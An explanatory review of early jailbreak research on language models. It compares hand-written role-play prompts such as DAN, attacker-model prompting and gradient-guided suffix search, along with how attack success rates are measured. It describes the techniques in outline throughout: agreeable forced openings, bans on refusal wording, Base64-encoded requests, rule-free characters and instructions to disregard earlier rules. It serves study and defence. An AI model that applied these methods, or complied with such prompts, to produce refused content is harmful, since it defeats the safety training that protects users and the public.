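# Jailbreak research on language models before the interpretability studies: hand-written prompts, automated prompting and brute-force search compared

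## What a jailbreak is and how attacks are measured

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a language model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Users were sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and academic researchers began studying them in mid-2023. The researchers built their own attacks, counted how often each one worked and tried to explain why. Some wrote prompts by hand, some used one language model to write prompts against another, and some ran programs that tested hundreds of thousands of character strings and kept whichever worked. For about a year, nearly all of them judged attacks by the model's output and measured little of what happened inside it.

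### Where refusals come from

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, it computes the probability p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives essentially the same answer every time. At higher temperatures it draws at random, so a prompt the model refuses on one try may get a full answer on the next.

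Developers shape these probabilities in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, as weeks or months of exposure to billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the model predicts badly, the training program adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. This produces a base model, which continues text. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. In instruction training, developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies so that it answers instead.

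Safety training then teaches the model to refuse some requests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the pipeline that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People write ideal answers for the model to imitate and compare the model's own answers with one another. A second network learns to predict those comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give answers that the second network scores highly. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a guide to shoplifting, such refusals become more probable. Instruction training and safety training use the same methods and often run together, so the distinction between them is one of purpose.

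Safety training does not remove what the model learned earlier. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that developers train a chat model for language modelling, following instructions and safety, and that these aims can conflict. The paper also distinguishes jailbreaks from the adversarial examples studied in older research, where a small change to an input makes a network fail. For example, stickers on a stop sign can lead a vision system to misread it. A jailbreak instead draws out an ability that the model has had since pre-training.

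In 2023, safety training already worked well against undisguised harmful requests. When Wei and colleagues sent 32 of these to two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered one and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none.

In a deployed product, the company usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message, and the model processes both as a single sequence of tokens. Companies may also add separate filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, so an attack can defeat a model's safety training and still fail against the product.

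### What counts as a jailbreak

Most later work follows, in substance, the definition given by Wei and colleagues. A prompt P asks for something the model's developer trained it to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′, and the attack succeeds if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. For example, suppose a developer has trained a model not to reveal the endings of novels, and P asks how a certain novel ends. P′ might ask the same question in another language, or add a string of odd characters to the end of P. If the model refuses P but reveals the ending in reply to P′, the change was a jailbreak. The reply need not be correct or useful. Wei and colleagues did not grade its quality because they were interested in whether the model had stopped refusing.

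In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user. By contrast, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, for instance when an assistant reads a web page where someone else has planted instructions. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for retraining a model until it stops refusing, which changes the model's weights rather than its prompt.

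Usage has never been this consistent. In March 2024 the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The categories also overlap. In a survey of attacks on AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, which excludes injections that merely redirect a permitted task. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used the word more broadly, calling a direct edit to a model's weights a "white-box jailbreak" even though the prompt is unchanged. Under the narrower definition, that edit belongs with retraining.

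### Three families of attack

The attacks of 2023 and 2024 fall into three families, which differ mainly in what the attacker has to spend.

In a hand-written attack, a person composes a readable text around the request, sees how the model responds and tries again. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* that this takes creativity and a good deal of manual labour, and does not scale. Their own method is an example of automated prompting. A second language model, the attacker model, writes a candidate prompt. The target model, the one under attack, replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker model uses the score to revise its prompt.

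Brute-force search uses computing power to try very many small changes to a prompt, keeping those that make the desired answer more likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to find adversarial suffixes, strings that are added to the end of a request and usually look like gibberish. They searched for a suffix that made an agreeable opening to the answer as probable as possible, measured by the product of token probabilities described above. They expected that a model that had begun to comply would continue.

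Their program chooses its changes using gradients, which estimate how much each possible token substitution would raise or lower that probability. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, which security researchers call white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Grey-box access lies between the two, and even plain query access varies, since some services return token probabilities along with the text.

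| Family | What the attacker spends | Access needed | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | A person's time | Black-box | Readable text |
| Automated prompting | Runs of a second model, and a judge | Black-box | Readable text |
| Brute-force search with gradients | Computing power | White-box, to the target or to a stand-in | Often an unreadable suffix |
| Brute-force search without gradients | Many queries | Answers, sometimes with token probabilities | Varies |

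In 2023, the attacks researchers could run on a model depended on their access to it. Anyone could download the weights of Llama 2, from Meta, or of Vicuna, an open chat model partly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude only as services, so outsiders could not run a gradient search on them directly. Zou and colleagues instead searched on open models and then tried the resulting suffixes on the closed ones.

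Vassilev and colleagues used nearly the same families in 2025, dividing jailbreak techniques into manual methods, automated model-based red teaming (red teaming is testing by deliberate attack) and optimization-based attacks. Some attacks combine methods from more than one family. Wei and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose which words in a request most needed disguising, and one of Zou's co-authors reworded the requests on which the team's suffixes had failed, spending up to 30 seconds on each.

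### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) calculates it separately for each type of jailbreak. A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether each attack worked, and judges disagree often enough to change published rates. Wei and colleagues labelled more than 5,000 outputs by hand, with a separate label for unclear cases. Arditi and colleagues used two automatic judges. One searched for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", which catches refusals but cannot tell a harmful answer from nonsense. The other was a model built to recognise harmful content.

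Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries. A query is one prompt sent to the target model, together with the model's answer. Chao and colleagues report the average number of queries over the requests on which the attack succeeded, which leaves out the queries spent on failures. They also put Zou's method at about 256,000 queries per request, from 500 rounds of search with 512 candidates in each. The attacker runs those queries on a local copy of the model, whereas a commercial service would charge for each one and might notice the pattern.

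Two further terms describe how widely an attack works. A universal attack is a single prompt change that succeeds on many different requests. Zou and colleagues tested for universality by fitting one suffix to 25 requests and then trying it on 100 others not used in the search. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model it was not developed against. An attack can have either property without the other.

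In a hypothetical test, a researcher collects 100 requests that models A and B both refuse when the requests are worded plainly. She develops one fixed prompt change using model A alone, applies it to all 100 requests and sends the altered versions to both models. The judge marks 40 of A's answers and 8 of B's as harmful.

The attack success rate is 40 per cent on A and 8 per cent on B. The figure for B measures transfer, which is how well an attack developed on another model works on B. It is poor evidence that B is the safer model, because an attack developed on B might succeed far more often. Both figures are also rough because they come from only 100 requests. If those requests are a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95 per cent range is about 31 to 50 per cent for A and about 4 to 15 per cent for B.

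The transfer figure also depends on the denominator. Zou and colleagues divide by every request tested, while Chao and colleagues carry over only the prompts that had already worked on the original model and divide by those. If B's eight successes are all among A's 40, the second method gives 8 out of 40, or 20 per cent, from the same answers.

A larger problem is that studies differ in how many tries they allow per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because the measure counts goals reached, not attacks that succeeded. If a model answers a request on 1 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, the number allowed in one well-known study they examine, is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent. Pooling different attacks can also raise the rate. No single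 attack by Wei and colleagues worked on more than 84 per cent of the 32 requests against Claude v1.3, but when they counted a request as broken if any of 28 attacks succeeded, the figure was 100 per cent. Such counts fairly represent a patient attacker, but it is unfair to compare them with the results of a method that had a single try.

The choice of requests can also inflate an attack success rate. In one large comparison of jailbreaks that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, models answered between 31 and 52 per cent of the supposedly harmful requests without any attack. Many of the requests were innocuous, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Researchers should therefore report an attack success rate alongside a baseline, the rate for the same requests sent unaltered. Mia and colleagues similarly argue that tests should credit a defence only with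 the protection it adds to a model's ordinary refusals.

### From July 2023 to June 2024

The main works of the period appeared within twelve months:

- July 2023: Wei and colleagues test 30 attacks, most of them hand-written, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Zou and colleagues publish their gradient-guided search for suffixes.
- August 2023: Shen and colleagues study the role-play prompts that users share online.
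- October 2023: Chao and colleagues introduce automated prompting with an attacker model.
- April 2024: Andriushchenko and colleagues attack leading models with random search, which needs no gradients.
- June 2024: Ball and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues publish studies of models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text.

The closing date is a little arbitrary, because other work led by Andy Zou had already examined Vicuna's internals during jailbreaks in 2023. Ball and colleagues note that it covered only two kinds of attack. Their own study covered 25, and Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models.

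All the models in these experiments are from earlier generations. Mia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that modern models often resist plain harmful requests better, but that automated and search-based attacks still get past their safety training.

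## Role-play prompts shared by users

On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, users found several ways around its refusals. At least one had stopped working within a week. Role-play spread furthest. The user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules, then puts the request to that character. For instance, a user who wants to know how a novel ends might ask the model to play someone who enjoys spoiling plots.

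### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known of these characters is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old student who gave only the name Walker posted the prompt on a Reddit forum in December 2022. He had seen other users there make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, reports that developing it took him about an hour and a half of testing.

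Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. Walker and others suspected OpenAI of intervening, though the company declined to comment. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Version 5.0, which went viral in February 2023, added a game in which the character lost points for refusing, with an empty threat that it would be deleted if it reached zero.

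Few of these users seem to have wanted anything dangerous. Walker told Getahun that the restrictions were blocking material that probably should have been allowed, and the user who wrote version 5.0 wanted to see how popular the post would be. A later survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), found similar motives: testing boundaries, entertainment, and getting information the chatbot had refused to give. Women made up 26 per cent of its 228 jailbreakers, compared with 42 per cent of the whole sample. People who knew more about chatbots were more likely to have tried jailbreaking them.

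### Jailbreak Chat

In early 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up jailbreakchat.com, a website for these prompts. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes how Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own. Visitors could submit more, try them out and vote on them.

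Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain in *JailbreaksOverTime* how the site ranked prompts. New prompts went through brief vetting, logged-in users voted them up or down, and the site listed them by upvotes minus downvotes. Users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that stopped working could fall in the ranking. The vote score is a much looser measure than an attack success rate, because voters did not all test prompts on the same fixed set of requests and nobody counted their failed attempts.

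*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) groups 78 prompts, taken from the site in April 2023, by strategy. Seventy-six relied on pretence, which changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the question the same. Fourteen presented the model as running with special privileges, and five disguised the request as another kind of task, such as translation. Some prompts used more than one strategy.

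The team then ran every prompt with 40 prohibited questions, five times each, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost $402.21, or about 1.3 cents each, so another person could try a prompt for almost nothing, however much effort had gone into writing it.

### A year of prompts from 14 sources

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest early study of such prompts. The first version, from August 2023, covered December 2022 to May 2023 and found 666 jailbreaks among 6,387 shared prompts. An expanded version extended the coverage to December 2023 and found 1,405 jailbreaks. The results below come from the expanded version unless otherwise stated.

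The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites (including Jailbreak Chat) and two public datasets. Users' own tags mostly determined which prompts counted as jailbreaks. For the first version, three people checked random samples of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts and agreed almost perfectly on how to classify them.

To find families of prompts, Shen and colleagues measured how many single-character edits would turn one text into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and ran a clustering algorithm on the result. This produced 131 clusters of similar prompts, which the paper calls communities. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters circulated for an average of 42 days and involved an average of two user accounts, compared with 208 days and 24 accounts for the 11 larger clusters.

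The earliest and most widely spread cluster, "Basic", contained the original DAN prompt and its near copies, which mostly repeated that the character has no rules. Prompts in the "Advanced" cluster combined tactics such as telling the model to disregard earlier instructions, claiming that a special mode was on, and demanding an answer even when the model had none. They averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for "Basic". Prompts in other clusters told the model to give its normal answer followed by a second character's contrary one, set the conversation in a fictional world, or declared it exempt from the usual rules.

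Shen and colleagues identified 28 accounts that had maintained jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its creators had asked others to keep it off public sites, where developers might see it.

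### How often the prompts worked

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts with questions about 13 categories of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited, including illegal activity, fraud, political lobbying and tailored legal advice. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each category, and the researchers reviewed them. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 larger clusters and asked every model each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples per model. The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the open models ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna.

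| Model | All questions, no jailbreak | All questions, average prompt | Illegal activity, no jailbreak | Illegal activity, average prompt | All questions, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 5.3% | 51.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 1.3% | 54.4% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 12.7% | 49.3% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 11.3% | 46.8% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 93.9% |
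| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 6.7% | 52.6% | 95.0% |

The rates over all questions are hard to interpret because the models answered so many of the questions without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 97 per cent of the lobbying questions when asked plainly but only 90 per cent with a jailbreak attached, because some of the characters it was told to play refused to discuss such a mundane topic. The questions on illegal activity are a better test. On those, the average prompt raised the rate by 35 to 53 percentage points for every model except Dolly, which had hardly any safety training to bypass.

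The best-prompt column shows the most successful of 55 prompts, chosen after testing, so a user choosing at random would have done worse. Still, 15 of the 55 worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5. A sample of 129 prompts from the smaller clusters averaged 64 per cent on the same model, so a prompt did not have to be popular to work. Five prompts exceeded 95 per cent on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. In the August 2023 version, the two strongest prompts reached 99 per cent on both models and had been online for over 100 days.

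These rates may be too high, because the judge was ChatGLM, which was itself one of the targets and matched human labels on about 90 per cent of a 400-answer sample. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used human labels instead. It tested 448 prompts from many of the same places on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, using questions written to break OpenAI's policies. Average success ranged from 20 to 29 per cent across its five types of prompt, even though it counted anything short of an explicit refusal as a success. The different questions explain part of this gap, and the different judges and model versions may explain the rest. Yu and colleagues also found GPT-4 much harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5, as Liu and colleagues had, whereas the two models have identical averages in the table.

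### Ninety-two people write their own

Collections of shared prompts overrepresent the ones that worked and contain little information about how hard they were to write. Yu and colleagues therefore recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and watched them try to write jailbreak prompts. All had used ChatGPT before, and 59 were between 18 and 25. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10, and the study classed them as novices and the rest as experts. In each group, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and 23 had to work without any language model.

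All participants tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop at any time, and each received a $15 gift card. Human annotators scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response.

Yu and colleagues conclude that users often succeeded regardless of expertise. They plot each group's best scores but do not state how many people succeeded. Still, experts were more likely to reach scores of 2 or 3 and to succeed in several ways, while some novices never got past a refusal. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores (p = 0.12).

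The novices and experts also worked differently. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the experts began by directly asking for the story, and all of these requests failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. Most of the experts imitated prompts they already knew, sometimes reusing the name DAN. Novices who kept going came up with role-play and false pretexts on their own, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. Some claimed that the answer would protect someone from harm, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed story.

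The sessions produced at least 766 failed attempts, more than eight per participant. When the researchers later had a language model rework those prompts, with up to 100 rounds for each, 729 of them succeeded. Together with Walker's hour and a half, the sessions suggest that an ordinary user with no technical training needed several tries and perhaps an hour or two to write a jailbreak for a 2023 model. The task was easy, though. The 448 collected prompts had done best in the misinformation category, and GPT-3.5 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4. A prompt written for one fake news story might also fail on other requests.

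### Easy to reuse, easy to recognise

The prompts that people shared online worked on other requests because the text about the character did not mention the harmful request. Piet and colleagues call these two parts the exploit and the payload. On Jailbreak Chat, the exploit typically ended in a placeholder, which users could replace with any question without changing anything else. Yu and colleagues found four prompts that succeeded more than half the time on average across all their questions and all three models.

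They tested which parts of the strongest of the four prompts mattered. Renaming the model's character made little difference, which fits the many DAN variants that differ only in name. Removing the statements that the character had no morals, or that it never refused, cut the success rate by almost half, and repeating those statements raised it.

This also made the prompts easy to spot. Thousands of people pasted in nearly the same long text, and its variants shared the passages that made it work. Developers could read the forums too. An article that Willison quoted in March 2023 describes how OpenAI had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it in mid-2023.

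Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts from the larger clusters succeeded on average 69 per cent of the time against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 67 per cent against the June version and 10 per cent against the November version. Without a jailbreak, the same questions worked about 41 per cent of the time on all three versions, so the model had not become stricter in general. The November version also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when the researchers attached the failed jailbreak prompts to them, so it was evidently reacting to the prompts rather than the questions. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

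The safeguard was sensitive to exact wording. Adding typing errors to 10 per cent of the words raised the best prompt's success from 48 to 86 per cent. Obscure prompts also remained more effective, and three from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80 per cent of the time. A broader rule against role-play would have blocked innocent users, since most of the jailbreaks closely resembled ordinary prompts for games and stories.

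Separate filters can adapt to reworded prompts more easily than chat models can, because a small classifier takes much less compute to retrain. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of prompts from 2023. It missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels, kept the miss rate to about 0.3 per cent. They assumed that attackers did not know about the filter or try to evade it.

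By 2025 shared prompts rarely worked on leading models. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports success rates of 2.8 per cent for prompts from Discord and 2.1 per cent for prompts from Reddit, although its tests differ too much from the 2023 ones for a direct comparison. People kept trading prompts. The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in spring 2023. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

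## Hand-written attacks built from hypotheses about safety training

People who traded role-play prompts found them by trial and error, but Wei and colleagues started by proposing two reasons why safety training might fail. They then wrote attacks that should succeed if those reasons were right and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. Later researchers have used the hypotheses both to design attacks and to classify them. For example, *SafeWork-R1* (2025) uses them as the two categories of its jailbreak test.

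### Competing objectives

A chat model is trained to model language, follow instructions and be safe, and these three aims rarely clash in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for cases where they do clash, and the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or writing an unlikely continuation.

One of their attacks asks the model to start its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks innocuous, and training penalises models for refusing innocuous instructions, so the model tends to obey. Text that begins with enthusiastic agreement seldom turns into a refusal one sentence later, so a model trained to predict text gives refusal a low probability. Another attack forbids the wording that models normally use to refuse, and a third requires a style that doesn't suit a formal refusal. Wei and colleagues explain DAN the same way, because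 its prompt gives dense instructions for playing the character and specifies how the character's answers begin.

They trace the clash to the training objective. In the reinforcement learning stage for InstructGPT, the training program adjusts the model to maximise roughly this sum:

reward − β × divergence + γ × fit to pre-training text

The reward is the score from the network that predicts human preferences. The divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their values before this stage. The weights β and γ set how much the last two terms count.

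Suppose the earlier model refuses a certain request 1 time in 10, but only 1 time in 1,000 once its reply has begun with an agreeable phrase. Making refusal almost certain adds about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the divergence without the phrase and ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 with it. Refusing after an agreeable opening must therefore increase the reward by about three times as much to be worthwhile.

### Mismatched generalization

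Pre-training covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. Their main example is Base64, a common encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. Large models learn to read Base64 during pre-training and can follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably contains few harmful requests in that form, so a model may understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

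Attackers can exploit the same gap with simple ciphers, synonyms for sensitive words, translation, unusual output formats, or a harmful request placed among several unrelated ones. In each case, the attacker looks for something the model can do that its safety training did not cover.

### Thirty methods and 349 requests

One of the 30 methods was a control that sent each request unaltered. Four were popular role-play templates from Jailbreak Chat, chosen by their rankings on 13 April 2023. Most of the others were simple attacks based on one of the hypotheses, combinations of these attacks, or versions with one part changed for comparison.

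The main test used 32 requests, including all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. The other 16 came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The companies had used such examples to guide safety training, so the models should have been likely to refuse these requests. For a second test, GPT-4 wrote 500 more. Removing near-duplicates left 338, and removing any that GPT-4 or Claude answered when asked plainly left 317. Wei and colleagues did not look at this set until they had collected the data, so they could not tailor their attacks to it. They tried only the three best attacks on it.

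They gave unclear replies a separate label, which distinguished models that had not understood a prompt from models that had refused it. They also applied every attack to a harmless question about a mythical creature to check whether the model could still answer it.

### Combining simple attacks

The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each attack got answered. One request is worth about 3 percentage points.

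| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Rules against refusal wording | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Encoded request and reply | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| These three combined | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The three plus style rules | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| The same plus website content and format rules | 94% | 81% | 3% |
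| Best role-play template on GPT-4 | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The largest combination succeeded almost as often on the 317 unseen requests, at 93 per cent on GPT-4 and 87 per cent on Claude. These figures come from one fixed attack with one try per request, so they do not depend on pooling.

It is less clear how much the simple attacks strengthened one another. If the first three had succeeded independently, an attacker who tried each in turn would have succeeded on about 61 per cent of the requests on GPT-4 and 48 per cent on Claude. By this rough estimate, combining them in one prompt helped on Claude, but on GPT-4 it may have done little more than reduce three attempts to one.

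In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found a similar gain on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A single technique succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, while a combination of two succeeded in five. They argue that this supports mismatched generalization, because safety training cannot cover every combination. They also suggest a different explanation, that the extra tasks overload the model. Testing one model is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

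The role-play template that scored 75 per cent on GPT-4 failed completely on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Under two of the four templates, Claude failed to answer even the harmless question. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, although their table shows one template succeeding on 3 of the 32 requests. Anthropic's training still did not protect Claude from the combined attacks.

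A harmful answer in these tests need not have been a useful one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested 37 methods on three models, using 313 requests and a stricter score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. Most methods scored well below their published success rates, partly because jailbreaks made the models less capable. Unusual encodings seemed especially likely to do this. But when Souly and colleagues took the best method for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on every model, so an attacker willing to try many methods could still get useful answers.

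### What the ablations establish

Wei and colleagues ran ablations, rerunning each attack with one part changed to see whether that part mattered. Replacing the agreeable opening with a plain greeting reduced success on GPT-4 from 22 to 6 per cent. Inverting the rules about refusal wording, so that the prompt encouraged apologies and disclaimers, reduced it from 25 per cent to zero.

The counts are 7 successes against 2 for the opening and 8 against 0 for the inverted rules. The result for the inverted rules is unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.008 on an exact paired test). The result for the opening is weaker, with p about 0.06 even if both requests that succeeded with the greeting also succeeded with the agreeable phrase. The GPT-3.5 result for the opening is stronger, with 9 successes against 1. On Claude, both versions of the opening failed on every request, so the comparison is uninformative.

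The ablations show that the content of the added instructions mattered, but not why. Mismatched generalization would predict the same result if safety training had never paired harmful requests with a demand for a set opening. The inverted rules are also an imperfect control, because they remove the pressure not to refuse but also push the model towards refusing. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights and acknowledged that their evidence was indirect.

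Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, could test the idea more directly because they used open models. They compared the token probabilities of the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma over a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When they forced the base version of Llama 2 to begin its replies with a stock refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase.

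When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 per cent. This is good evidence that a compliant opening makes refusal much less likely.

It also suggests why training doesn't fix this weakness. People who write example answers hardly ever begin a harmful reply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores for its own replies, and once those replies reliably begin with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from. Adding training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals made the models more robust.

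Open models still had this weakness in 2026. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) forced five of them to begin their answers with agreeable openings and obtained harmful answers 49.6 per cent of the time on average. Its proposed defence reduced that to 21.7 per cent.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of both of Wei's hypotheses in one experiment with prompts that break off partway. Training a model to refuse three kinds of incomplete prompt made it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds, as mismatched generalization would predict. The training also helped more with complete prompts than with incomplete ones, which the paper attributes to a conflict between refusing abruptly and continuing the text coherently.

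### Why encoded requests worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5

GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34 per cent of the encoded requests and refused the rest. GPT-3.5 answered 3 per cent and refused 6 per cent, and its other replies were unclear. It also failed the harmless question when that was encoded. GPT-3.5 gave fewer harmful answers because it could not read encoded requests reliably, not because it had learned to refuse them better than GPT-4 had. The combined attacks all included encoding, so they failed on GPT-3.5 for the same reason.

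The attack worked far better with both the request and the reply encoded, so unfamiliar input was only part of the explanation. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, success fell to 9 per cent on GPT-4 and zero on Claude. When they encoded only the reply, the rates were 6 and 3 per cent. They conclude that encoding the request matters more, but the difference on GPT-4 is one request out of 32, and on Claude encoding only the reply had the higher success rate.

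This is probably because when a model writes in plain text, its own words can cue it to refuse. In one failed attack, GPT-4 wrote out the decoded request and then declined it. An encoded reply removes much of that cue. So, like the agreeable-opening attack, the attack meant to demonstrate mismatched generalization also depended on how the reply began.

The same pattern appears in much newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal performance, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, given maximum time to reason, lost 7.7 per cent, partly because stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. The study measured how much ability survived a jailbreak, so it does not show that the stronger models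 refused less often. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that safety training still weakened or failed when leading models communicated in newly learned ciphers.

Evidence from outside jailbreaking suggests that safe behaviour can be harder to generalise than other behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate safe and unsafe teachers in drone navigation and customer-management tasks. The models copied both about equally well in training, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. The gap is not inevitable, though. OpenAI found evidence that rewarding traits such as honesty in one domain, like health, can improve a model's behaviour in others.

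The two hypotheses may also be incomplete. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) add a third cause, lack of robustness, where safety training covers a kind of harmful request too thinly and small changes to the prompt can still defeat it. They also needed a category for mixed attacks, which would include Wei's combinations, and they write that the reasons for these failures are still not understood well enough.

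### Whether larger models are safer

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve either problem. A larger model trained on the same objective still has the trade-off between refusing and continuing text, and it gains new abilities that safety training must also cover. They pointed out that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in one simple letter-substitution cipher, but its successor might.

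Their evidence came mainly from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which is a weak test of scale because the two models also differed in their training. The results were mixed, since GPT-4 resisted the role-play templates better. The argument about the objective is also uncertain, because a trade-off that exists at every size can still shrink as models grow, if larger models learn more precisely when to refuse.

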